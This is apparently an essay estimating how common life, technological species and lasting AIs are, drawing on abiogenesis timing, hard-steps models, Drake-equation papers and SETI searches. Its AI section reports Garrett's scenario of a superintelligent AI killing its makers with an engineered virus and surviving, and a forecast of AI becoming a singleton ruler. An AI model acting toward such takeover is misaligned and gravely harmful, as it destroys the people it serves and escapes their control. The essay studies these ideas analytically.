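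The beaker argument partly answers Lumina's complaint that the distribution used by Sandberg and colleagues leaves only 2% of the probability for fractions between 1% and 99%, because it implies that fractions in this range are unlikely. It doesn't establish how much probability each extreme deserves, or how small the fraction could be at the low extreme.

### What the early start adds

Observers are bound to find that life began on their planet, but it could have begun early or late. Earth had oceans by 4.4 billion years ago, and signs of life appear within the next several hundred million years. If life were hard to start, we might expect it to have taken longer.

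The selection effect weakens this evidence too. Suppose intelligence always takes 3.7 billion years to evolve from the first life, and Earth has 0.9 billion habitable years left. Life would have had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago for intelligence to evolve in time, and planets where it began later would have no observers.

Spiegel and Turner compare how probable life's early start on Earth is under two extremes. If life starts very quickly, an early start is practically certain. If life is very rare but happened to start in time for observers to evolve, it is equally likely to have started at any point in the time available. The chance of an early start is then the longest time life could have taken to begin, divided by the time available. In their optimistic case, life took no more than 0.2 billion years and had 3 billion available, so the evidence favours fast over slow by 15 to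 1. In their most conservative cases, life may have taken 0.8 billion of the 0.9 billion years available, so the evidence favours fast by only 1.1 to 1.

The required evolution time is a guess in these calculations. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats it as unknown and estimates both rates together. Let T be the length of time Earth stays habitable and t_L the time by which life had left its first trace. The odds in favour of a fast start are then at least

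T / (2 × t_L)

The formula changes slightly if t_L is large. The 2 is there because the two waiting times must both fit into the same window. When life and intelligence are both slow to arise, a late start for life leaves less time for intelligence, so planets with observers are disproportionately ones where life started early. This halves the strength of the evidence. If intelligence evolves faster than the formula assumes, the odds go up.

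If Earth is habitable for 5.3 billion years in total, a Bayesian analysis based on undisputed microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago gives odds of 2.8 to 1 that life begins quickly, rather than slowly, under Earth-like conditions. The odds rise to 8.7 to 1 if disputed traces of carbon in crystals 4.1 billion years old came from living things. The same analysis gives odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

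In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) updated the calculation after another team dated the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends, to about 4.2 billion years ago. The odds in favour of life starting quickly rose to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. They stay above 10 to 1 however long the biosphere has left, even if an unknown civilisation had already appeared on Earth 350 million years ago.

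The last column of the table below applies each result to the 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, assuming that every planet Sandberg and colleagues count as habitable resembles the early Earth.

| Analysis | Earliest life, billion years ago | Odds of fast over slow | Chance of being alone, starting from 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegel and Turner, conservative | 3.2 | 1.1 | 36% |
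| Spiegel and Turner, optimistic | 3.8 | 15 | 5% |
| Kipping, microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 | 20% |
| Kipping, carbon traces | 4.1 | 8.7 | 8% |
| Kipping, common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 | 5% |

The newest odds would remove most of the case that the universe is empty if they applied everywhere, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

All of these odds apply only to planets with Earth-like conditions. Kipping stresses that such conditions could be extremely rare, in which case life might start quickly on planets like ours and almost nowhere else. Spiegel and Turner add that if the rate at which life begins varies between planets, observers will tend to live on planets where it is unusually high. A fast start on Earth would then be a poor guide to the average habitable planet.

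The odds also depend on the assumption that life could have started at any time while Earth was habitable. If the right chemistry existed only on the young planet, life had to start early or not at all, so an early date is no surprise. If life could begin only in the first 500 million years, Kipping's method gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 with the 4.2-billion-year date, and the chance of being alone would be about 23%. Nobody knows how long the window was, and Sandberg and colleagues use values of t as low as 10 million years.

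The estimate of when the common ancestor lived is also recent and indirect, and Kipping warns that it may not survive scrutiny. Endres notes that this ancestor seems to have been surprisingly sophisticated, with an early immune system and a place in an established ecosystem. Simpler life must have come before it, so if the date is right, life had even less time to begin. The ancestor's sophistication could also be a sign that the date is too early.

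Even at 13 to 1, the evidence doesn't favor one degree of rarity over another. Once life is rare enough that a second origin on the same planet is unlikely, the early date is just as probable whether life begins on one planet in a million or one in 10¹⁰⁰. The evidence lowers the total probability of the slow cases but leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Someone who was confident enough beforehand that life is extremely rare can still believe it. Brewer and colleagues likewise conclude that the early start does not rule out low rates.

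### A second origin

Finding life that began independently of ours would be far stronger evidence. We had to find life on our own planet, but, as Spiegel and Turner point out, we didn't have to find it anywhere else, so Carter's selection effect would not apply to a second example.

Suppose we examined one other habitable planet, chosen without knowing whether it had life, and found life there. This would be a million times less probable if life begins on one habitable planet in a million than if it begins on all of them. Under the distribution used by Sandberg and colleagues, there is a 48% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in a hundred. The discovery would reduce that chance to less than 0.01%. Finding life only after searching a thousand planets would be weaker evidence, since a rate of around one in a thousand would explain it well. Either discovery would nearly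 eliminate the possibility that the observable universe is empty because life rarely begins, although it might still be empty because intelligence is rare.

Life found elsewhere would count as a second origin only if it began separately from ours. Rocks can travel between Mars and Earth, so Martian microbes might be our distant relatives. Life around another star would be much clearer evidence of a separate origin. Kipping estimates that an object from another planetary system hits Earth about once every 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry life for them to have seeded Earth in the time available.

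Earth is the only confirmed example of life, and Brewer and colleagues still described it that way in October 2026. The leading candidate for evidence of life on Mars is a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover sampled in 2024. It contains minerals that microbes often help to form on Earth, and in 2025 NASA called it a potential biosignature, meaning a possible sign of life that needs more study. Chemistry without life might also have produced the minerals, and the sample is still on Mars.

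The best-known candidate for life outside the solar system is the planet K2-18 b, about 124 light years away. In 2025 a team led from the University of Cambridge reported signs in its atmosphere of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from marine microbes. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found the evidence too weak to support the claim. There was a similar dispute earlier over methane on Mars. When Spiegel and Turner wrote, one analysis had found about 20 parts per billion in the atmosphere, while another put the amount at no more than about three.

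## How often life leads to a technological species

Earth has had life for around four billion years, and as far as anyone knows only one of its species has ever built a radio telescope. Most attempts to judge how unusual that is start from a coincidence that Carter noticed. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear here, and the brightening Sun will probably end complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for their timescales to be so close. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how rarely unrelated timescales match. Of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of the year Earth takes to orbit the Sun.

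If evolution usually produced a technological species in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually needs much longer, most planets never produce one, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter preferred the second possibility, which implies that species like ours are very rare.

### The hard-steps model

A hard step is an evolutionary transition that has a small, constant chance of happening each year, with an expected wait far longer than the time T for which the planet stays habitable. If the expected wait is a, the chance that the step happens within a much shorter time t is very close to t/a. For n steps, multiply the separate chances and divide by n!, because the steps have to happen in one particular order out of n! possible ones:

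chance of finishing by time t ≈ tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The chance that a planet produces a technological species grows as tⁿ, where t is how long the planet stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

Among planets that complete all n steps within T, the share that had finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, which does not depend on the steps' expected waits. Their steps fall like n random points in the window, dividing it into n + 1 gaps that average T/(n + 1). On these planets, a step with an expected wait of 10³⁰ years therefore takes no longer on average than one with an expected wait of a trillion years. Hanson (1998) points out in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the time left after the last step is also one of these gaps, so it should be about as long as the others.

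Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each with an expected wait much longer than a lifetime. About 40% of people still develop cancer, because a body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells. The risk rises with age as the power law predicts.

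The dates of evolutionary steps on a planet that produced a technological species give some information about n, the number of hard steps, but none about how hard each step was. The number of civilisations depends heavily on both. The table below shows how many technological species to expect if life has begun on all 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets in the observable universe and n equally hard steps remain.

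| Hard steps after life | Each wait 100 times T | Each wait 1,000 times T | Each wait 10,000 times T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 2 × 10¹² | 200 million | 17,000 |
| 6 | 6 million | 6 | 0.000006 |
| 8 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

If a single step were a million times less likely, each of these numbers would be a million times smaller, but the fossil record of a planet that produced a technological species would look the same.

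### Earth's timetable

If the window opened with Earth's first oceans and complex life has 1.1 billion years left, the window is 5.5 billion years long. Setting the remaining 1.1 billion years equal to T/(n + 1), where T is the window's length and n is the number of hard steps, gives a best guess of four steps. One possible set is the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Complex (eukaryotic) cells have a nucleus and make up all animals, plants and fungi.

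| Transition | Average date if all four were hard, billion years ago | Approximate actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.3 | 3.8 or earlier |
| Complex cells | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | 1.2 or earlier |
| Intelligence | 0 | 0 |

The apparently close match is weak evidence because the model predicts equal gaps only on average. With four steps, a single gap has a standard deviation of 0.9 billion years around its average of 1.1 billion. Our arrival date is also weak evidence about the number of steps, n. The probability density for finishing four-fifths of the way through the window is proportional to n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. This is only about twice as high for four steps as for one, and about the same for twelve as for one.

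Published counts vary accordingly. Carter first proposed one or two steps because he expected the biosphere to last as long as the Sun burns steadily, about another five billion years. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), after climate models improved. Hanson and colleagues get 3.9 steps from the time remaining and 12.5 from the time life took to appear, and settle on a middle estimate of at least six.

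The end date may also be later than assumed. In older models, plants run out of carbon dioxide about a billion years from now, because a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes the gas from the air. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used recent evidence that weathering is less sensitive to temperature than previously thought, and found that land plants could survive for up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until the heat kills them. That lowers the best guess to between two and three hard steps. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tested two processes that could cancel this extension and found that they probably don't.

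Dead ends could also distort the count. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* points out that a hard step may have to compete with a faster transition to a dead end. When the hard step happens first, it tends to happen early, so an early date doesn't show that a step was easy.

### Conditions a planet meets or misses once

A planet gets only one chance to meet some requirements, such as forming with a suitable mass, composition and distance from its star. These try-once steps multiply the chance of success by a constant but don't change the power law or the spacing of the hard steps. The dates of events in Earth's history therefore can't be used to work out how many try-once steps there were or how improbable they were.

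The "Rare Earth" argument, from Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's book of that name, relies partly on conditions like these. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) mentions a possible example involving the chemistry of a planet's interior. On some worlds, volcanic gases and rocks might consume oxygen as fast as photosynthesis produces it, so the air never becomes breathable.

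Suppose there are ten independent conditions, each met by one planet in ten. About six of the Milky Way's 60 billion habitable-zone planets would then meet all ten. With fifteen conditions, the galaxy would probably have no suitable planet, but the observable universe would still have about four million. Sandberg and colleagues leave conditions like these to their later factors, but their range for intelligence is only wide enough to cover three.

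### How long the steps might take

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues first chose the four transitions in the table above, then estimated how long each should be expected to take. Their prior for each expected wait was log-uniform, from a few minutes (about as fast as bacteria divide) to 10¹⁹ years. They updated this prior on the dates of the transitions, correcting for Carter's selection effect.

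The dates of transitions on Earth are better evidence against short expected waits than against long ones. If a transition took a billion years, an expected wait of 100 million years is very unlikely. But expected waits of 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ years fit the dates equally well, because observers would find the transition in their past either way. Assuming two transitions, life and intelligence, the team estimates a probability of over 90% that an Earth-like planet has less than a 1% chance of completing both. Assuming three or four transitions, that probability is 99%.

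The paper also reports how much probability falls below chances of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁴, and these figures appear to contain an error. With two transitions and a maximum wait of 10¹⁹ years each, the chance of finishing within 5.2 billion years cannot be lower than about 10⁻¹⁹. The published table nevertheless puts 32% of the probability below 10⁻²⁴. Its entries closely match the stated priors if the thresholds are powers of e instead of powers of ten. On that reading, "10⁻¹²" is really about one in 160,000 and "10⁻²⁴" about one in 26 billion. Approximate recalculation with the stated priors and true powers of ten gives much less extreme results:

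| Transitions included | Below 10⁻¹², as published | Below 10⁻¹², recalculated | Below 10⁻²⁴, as published | Below 10⁻²⁴, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 75% | 20% | 32% | 0% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 94% | 60% | 70% | 1–2% |
| All four | 99% | 80% | 89% | 15% |

The correction does not change the conclusion that most Earth-like planets fail to produce a technological species. But these priors do not imply that we are probably alone in the observable universe. With all four transitions and 4 × 10²¹ planets, there is about a 25% chance that the expected number of technological species is below one. Raising the maximum wait from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁹ years increases that to about 90%. Fossils cannot help us choose between the two limits, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that any upper limit will be controversial.

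The choice of transitions matters for a similar reason. Each additional transition adds a prior that allows enormous waits, which lowers the estimated chance of success before any dates are included. Under the priors alone, the probability that a planet has more than about a 14% chance of completing them all drops from 42% with two transitions to 18% with four.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that some evolutionary transitions may typically take a long time because they need several unlikely things to happen at once. The first complex cell seems to have formed when one microbe took in another, yet the machinery that cells now use to swallow things exists only in complex cells. The merged cell then had to evolve protection against stray genes from the absorbed microbe before they ruined its own genes. Human language might likewise have depended on a rare combination of genes that were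 useless separately, though other researchers think it evolved gradually, as eyes did.

In a review discussed in a letter in Inference, Charles Lineweaver accepted that humans were unlikely to evolve on Earth but denied that this makes intelligence rare elsewhere, because life on other planets need not go through the same transitions. Carl Sagan had argued earlier that intelligence could be likely if there were many routes to it, even if each one was improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier routes existed, we should expect our own ancestors to have taken one. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that we are typical of intelligent species.

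### The case that no step was hard

Mills and colleagues, who include geobiologists and astronomers, dispute the first step of Carter's argument. Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason for it to have been delayed on Earth. They think it was delayed because Earth was unsuitable for intelligent life for most of its history.

Oxygen is their main example. The air had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. By this estimate, Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals need far less oxygen, but even they could hardly have evolved before its first rise.

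Oxygen can't explain when life began or when the photosynthesis that produced the oxygen evolved. The paper suggests other constraints on these events, including meteorite impacts and oceans that may have been hotter than 70 °C, though the evidence for such hot oceans is disputed.

Some transitions seem to have happened only once, which also supports the idea of hard steps. Mills and colleagues consider five popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. They suggest three ways a probable event could look unique.

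Earlier or parallel versions may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Algae and plants descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, biologists probably would not know about them.

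The first organisms to evolve an ability can also prevent others from evolving it by taking the available food, light or space. Bacteria evolved two chemically different ways of getting energy from light, and the bacteria using each one may have kept newcomers from evolving a similar one.

A successful lineage may destroy the conditions it arose in. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and later added oxygen to it. Humans may be another example, if our ancestors drove other human species to extinction before any of them could develop technology.

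### What would tell the two apart

These explanations weaken the evidence for hard steps, but they aren't evidence that the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative. Suppose that oxygen opened a window for humans 400 million years ago and that it will close in 1.1 billion years. If exactly one hard step remained when the window opened, the chance that it would fall within the first 400 million years is 27%. If two remained, the chance that both would is 7%. The timing of our appearance is therefore quite compatible with one hard step after the rise of oxygen, which is enough to make technological species arbitrarily rare.

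In a related test that predates the new paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that land vertebrates and intelligence became possible only after oxygen rose 800 million years ago. This shifted probability towards faster evolution, but more than 60% of it remained on chances of success that they reported as below 10⁻¹². If the same unit error applies, the threshold is about one in 160,000, so success would still be rare.

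The only direct published reply to Mills and colleagues seems to be Hanson's blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?* He grants that each known transition might have been delayed until the environment was right. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between transitions to be similar to each other and to the time Earth has left, unless several steps were hard. He adds that without hard steps, some very improbable try-once step has to explain why we see no expanding civilisations, and that Mills and colleagues don't propose one.

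The even spacing of candidate hard steps in Earth's history is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it seems. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between their five candidates differ by a factor of only two to three. If all five were hard steps, the four gaps would be within a factor of three of each other only 10% of the time. The candidates are more evenly spaced than the model would usually predict, perhaps because people choose them with the spacing in mind.

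Hanson's point about the time remaining is harder to answer. We still need to explain why oxygen took billions of years to build up, rather than ten million or a trillion. If the buildup usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, Carter's argument applies to the planet's chemistry instead of its biology, and technological species are still rare. Mills and colleagues accept that this would bring back a version of the hard-steps model, but they suspect that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis existed, and that it might rise faster on other planets.

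Several discoveries could settle parts of the dispute:

- **A second origin of the same trait.** If complex cells have an expected wait of a trillion years, the chance of a second origin in two billion years is only 0.2%. Some puzzling fossils from before the age of animals might be independent mergers of microbes, and confirming even one would rule out extremely long waits for this transition.
- **Better dates for oxygen.** Some reconstructions put enough oxygen for animals in the air hundreds of millions of years before animals appear as fossils, while others have it arriving at about the same time. A long delay would show that oxygen was not what held animals back.
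- **The air of other planets.** If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets. Finding it would show that photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen are not hard, although complex cells and intelligence still might be.
- **Planets of red dwarfs.** These stars can last a trillion years, which gives hard steps far more time. Since we orbit a different kind of star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth.

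Evidence that a transition happened earlier would help much less. Even if complex cells were three billion years old, the expected wait could still be more than a trillion years.

### Compared with the uncertainty about life

Published estimates of this fraction range from nearly one to extremely small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that estimates and models span some 100 orders of magnitude, both for this fraction and for the origin of life. The distributions that researchers actually use for the two are much less alike than those ranges. In the table below, the last two rows cover complex cells, sex and intelligence, but leave out the origin of life to avoid counting it twice.

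| Factor and assumptions | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Life, Sandberg and colleagues | 29 |
| Intelligence, Sandberg and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Three later transitions, waits up to 10¹⁹ years | about 5 |
| Three later transitions, waits up to 10²⁹ years | about 10 |

The origin of life would still account for around 90% or more of the variance in the whole estimate if either of the wider ranges for intelligence replaced the narrow one. One reason to treat the two factors differently is that natural selection can help only once life exists. That reason does not apply to any later transition that needed many changes at once, and biologists have not ruled out that complex cells or language arose that way.

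## How often a technological species leads to AI

A technological species might leave no AI behind because it dies out before building one, because it decides against building one, or because the AI soon stops working. The last factor in the count is therefore itself a product:

fraction yielding AI = (chance of surviving long enough) × (chance of choosing to build AI) × (chance that the AI or its successors persist)

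AI here means general AI, a machine that can do most of the intellectual work its makers can do. Each of the three probabilities assumes that the previous step succeeded. The third excludes AIs that soon fail, because they have little relevance to trade. If all three probabilities are one half, one technological species in eight produces a lasting AI.

### Earth as the only example

People first sent messages by radio in the 1890s and built the first dish-shaped radio telescope in 1937. Programs that could write, code and answer questions on most subjects appeared in the early 2020s, about 130 years after radio. By June 2026, researchers were using them to help with papers. For example, Ivliev (2026) used two commercial models to draft text and survey the literature for *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

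Machines still depend on people to keep them running. Ivliev notes that nothing humans have built can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth, and that no AI has run an off-world facility for decades on its own. SpaceX has unveiled a satellite design for running AI computers in orbit, but Ivliev treats such plans as commercial ambitions. His rough guess is that self-sustaining industry in space is 50 to 200 years away.

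Earth's history is good evidence that general AI is technically possible for other species, because physics is the same everywhere and they could use the same methods. It is weaker evidence about what they would choose, and it doesn't yet show whether an AI outlasts its makers. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if Earth's path isn't special and leads to an AI that spreads through the galaxy, we should expect the same elsewhere, but Earth has not yet produced such an AI.

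Even if Earth produced a lasting AI, the fraction of technological species that do so could be low. If the fraction were one in ten, there would be a 10% chance that the first species we examined had produced one. A log-uniform prior from 0.0001 to 1 puts 75% of the probability on fractions below one in ten. One success, in a species chosen at random, would reduce that to 10%.

We did not choose Earth at random, however. Only a species that has thought of building AI asks how many AIs exist, so species that never invent computers are missing from the sample. This selection effect is weaker than Carter's, since a species can think of AI and still fail to build it. If the effect were complete, we would learn nothing from Earth's success and the 75% figure would not change.

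### Surviving and choosing

The short gap between radio and AI limits how many species ordinary disasters could eliminate before AI appears. With a constant 1% risk of extinction each year, a species has a 27% chance of lasting 130 years and about a 4% chance of lasting 330 years, the upper end of Ivliev's estimate for self-sustaining machines. At 5% a year, only about one species in 800 would last 130 years.

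A species that decides not to build AI must stop every group that could build it from doing so, for as long as the species keeps the ability. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) doubts that humans could enforce such a rule, because some nations would be tempted to break it and the technology would advance faster than regulators could respond. There may also be more than one route to AI. A commenter on *The great filter is early or AI is hard*, a LessWrong post, suggests that some species may have brains that are easy to scan and simulate.

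*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) argues for a much lower factor. It proposes that advanced species have too few children and die out, while their machines remain tools because they never become conscious. Its evidence is that we see no machines colonising the galaxy. But we would also see none if technological species were rare, and a machine might not need consciousness to run a factory or build a copy of itself.

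### When AI destroys its makers

Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks AI may be what ends most civilisations. Rival groups might use it in weapons and set off a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers with an engineered virus. He expects this to happen before a species can settle other planets, because AI advances faster than space travel. Civilisations would then use radio for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, Garrett gets

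N ≈ 0.01 × L

so the galaxy would have one or two radio-using civilisations at a time.

At 0.01 new civilisations per year, 100 million would arise in the galaxy over ten billion years, and nearly all would build AI. The number of surviving AIs would depend on how the civilisations ended. A nuclear war could destroy an AI along with its makers, but an AI that killed its makers with a virus would still be running and would count as an AI of independent origin. If one civilisation in a thousand left an AI that lasted, the galaxy would now contain about 100,000 such AIs.

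This is closely related to a standard objection to the idea that AI explains the Fermi observation. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) points out that an AI that wiped out its makers and spread would be the kind of expanding life we don't see. *Beware future filters*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, credits the researcher Katja Grace with the point and applies it to AIs powerful enough to leave a visible mark on the universe. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy.

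Some commenters on the LessWrong post reply that an AI might destroy its makers and then stay at home, or that no machine could survive a journey between stars. Either possibility would weaken Lewis's argument about what we should see, but the AI would still exist. A species might also send out self-copying probes before it died. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) says such probes would need AI to function, so the species' AI would outlast it in this case too.

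Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, later reached the same figure of one or two detectable civilisations by a different route. In this version AI speeds up technology so much that civilisations soon stop using anything we could detect. The detectable period is the logarithm of the total improvement in a technology divided by its growth rate:

years detectable = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

K_min is the level of technology at which a civilisation becomes detectable, K_max is the level at which it stops being detectable, and α is the yearly growth rate. A civilisation whose technology improves a millionfold between these levels is detectable for about 100 years if its technology doubles every five years, and about 20 years if it doubles every year. Garrett notes a partial precedent on Earth, where radio output shifted within 50 years from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions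 of weak, mobile devices.

The two papers therefore predict the same number of detectable civilisations but very different numbers of lasting AIs, so counting detectable civilisations can't show which is right. If collapse always destroys the AI too, almost none exist at any one time. If civilisations survive but become undetectable, the galaxy could contain up to 100 million AIs.

### Linked equations for biology and AI

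*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) uses one Drake equation for biological civilisations that can communicate between stars and another for AIs that can. Most of the ranges come from Sandberg and colleagues, including 0.01 to 1 for the fraction of intelligent species that develop interstellar communication. De Visscher assumes that building a communicating AI is a second step as difficult as the first, though there is no separate evidence for how difficult it is. This assumption gives 0.0001 to 1 for the fraction of intelligent species that produce such an AI.

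Life is fairly common in the model. The median fraction of habitable planets with life is 0.13, with only a 10% chance that the fraction is below about one in 100,000. De Visscher excludes much lower values because theories that need a universe vastly larger than the observable one are hard to test.

The main runs differ only in how long each kind of intelligence lasts. The last two columns give the probability that the expected number of AIs exceeds De Visscher's threshold for considering them present.

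| Median lifetime, biological | Median lifetime, AI | Median number in the galaxy, biological | Median number in the galaxy, AI | AI in the galaxy | AI in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 0.46 | 0.68 | 48% | 99.5% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 68 | 0.68 | 48% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 0.46 | 103 | 75% | 99.97% |

De Visscher concludes that most intelligence in the universe is probably artificial. That conclusion depends partly on the paper's rule of counting a region as dominated by AI whenever the expected number of AIs is above the threshold, however many biological civilisations there are. The rule assumes that AIs spread faster. In the second row, biological civilisations are 100 times as numerous, yet the paper puts the probability of AI dominance at 48% and of biological dominance at 29%.

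AIs can outnumber biological civilisations at a given moment if they last longer. But however long they last, AIs of independent origin can't outnumber all the technological species that have ever existed, because each one needs such a species to build it.

The published numbers of AIs also look too low for the stated inputs. When the lifetimes are equal, the equations differ only in the communication factor, and the stated ranges should put the two medians about a factor of ten apart. The published medians differ by a factor of 100, as do the two first percentiles and the two ninety-ninth percentiles. These differences fit an AI range of 0.0001 to 0.01. With the stated range, the first two rows would give about a 60% chance of AI in the galaxy instead of 48%.

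The assumption about how often life arises matters much more. When De Visscher lowered the median fraction of habitable planets with life to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, the chance of AI in the observable universe fell from 99.5% to 25%, and the chance in the galaxy fell from 48% to 3.5%.

### How much uncertainty the AI factor adds

If the AI factor is log-uniform between 0.0001 and 1, its base-10 logarithm has a variance of 1.33, compared with 852 for the origin of life in the distribution used by Sandberg and colleagues. The AI factor therefore adds less than 0.2% of the total variance. Widening its range to ten orders of magnitude would raise that to about 1%.

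The chance that the expected number in the observable universe is below one rises only slightly, from 35% for technological species to 36% for AIs. But the average number of AIs is about a ninth of the average number of technological species, because this AI factor has a mean of 0.11.

One reason to expect a narrower range here than for life is that engineers can learn from a failed attempt and try again, whereas random chemistry may gain nothing from nearly assembling the right molecule. For the factor to be far below one in 10,000, something would have to stop almost every species from producing a lasting AI despite their differences, such as a technical flaw that eventually destroyed every AI. Such a flaw would affect all species, so adding more of them would not make a lasting AI much more likely.

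### Several AIs from one species

Rival AI projects on one planet are likely to have much in common, since their builders share knowledge, hardware and political dangers, so their chances of success are not independent. If ten projects each had a separate 10% chance of producing a lasting AI, the species would have a 65% chance of producing at least one. If a single war or a shared design fault determined whether all ten succeeded or failed, the chance would be only 10%.

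The average number of AIs per species is one in both cases, so multiplying it by the number of species gives the same result whether 65% or 10% of species leave an AI. The AI factor should therefore be the chance that a species leaves at least one.

A species that builds several AIs might also end up with only one. Naudé cites a forecast that a superintelligent AI would become a singleton, a single agency with the highest authority over its world, within about forty years. That species would then add one to the total, whether we count agents or independent origins. If rival AIs survived with different goals, their histories and reasoning might still be closely related.

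### If AI-run civilisations expand quietly

Ivliev proposes that an AI able to run industry in space would usually expand without becoming conspicuous. It would send small probes to other stars as backups, archives and observatories, and limit their copying to keep them under control. He estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collector near Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to every star within about 100 light years.

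He argues that this is worthwhile whenever pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes. The formula assumes that the backups would work. If they had only a small chance of restoring the civilisation, pV would have to be multiplied by that chance, though probes this cheap might still be worth sending.

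Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation of this kind arose where it could have reached us, because otherwise we might expect to find its probes. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (Zuckerman, 2026) draws a similar conclusion for civilisations passing within about 100 light years over the past few billion years. But Ivliev acknowledges that searches for alien objects in the solar system are underdeveloped and that small, inactive probes would be hard to find. He also predicts that expansion is quiet, which weakens his evidence that it hasn't happened.

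If he is right about both the quietness and the absence, the AI factor could be low because most technological species fail before their machines can sustain themselves. The absence could equally mean that few such species arose nearby. If he is right only about the quietness, the galaxy could contain many AIs that don't produce the waste heat astronomers look for. Quiet AIs might also leave inhabited planets alone, letting new species evolve there and build their own AIs.

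## What the absence of visible aliens rules out

Astronomers have found no confirmed sign of technology from anywhere but Earth. This Fermi observation is evidence against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis says we should have seen something. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new probability of N ∝ old probability of N × chance of seeing nothing if N is correct

Suppose a search examines n stars and would recognise a transmitter at any of them. If a fraction f of stars have one, the chance of finding none is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n. Finding nothing at a thousand stars therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any f above about 0.3%. But the search would almost certainly find nothing if f were one in a billion, so a null result can exclude high values of f while providing almost no evidence against the long tail of very low ones.

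Searches miss some signals, so *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot 2026) divides the upper limit by the share of signals the software catches and by the share of the time the transmitter points at Earth. If a transmitter points at Earth 1% of the time, the upper limit is a hundred times higher.

### Searches of nearby stars

Astronomers have run more than 200 searches since 1960, mostly for radio signals. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) notes that these searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and that they limit how common detectable signs of technology can be rather than how common technology itself can be.

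Most radio searches look for signals a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces them. Margot's team searched for such signals with the Green Bank Telescope. A telescope aimed at one star also picks up the stars behind it, and *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) uses a model of the galaxy to estimate that 1,229 such pointings covered 6.2 million stars.

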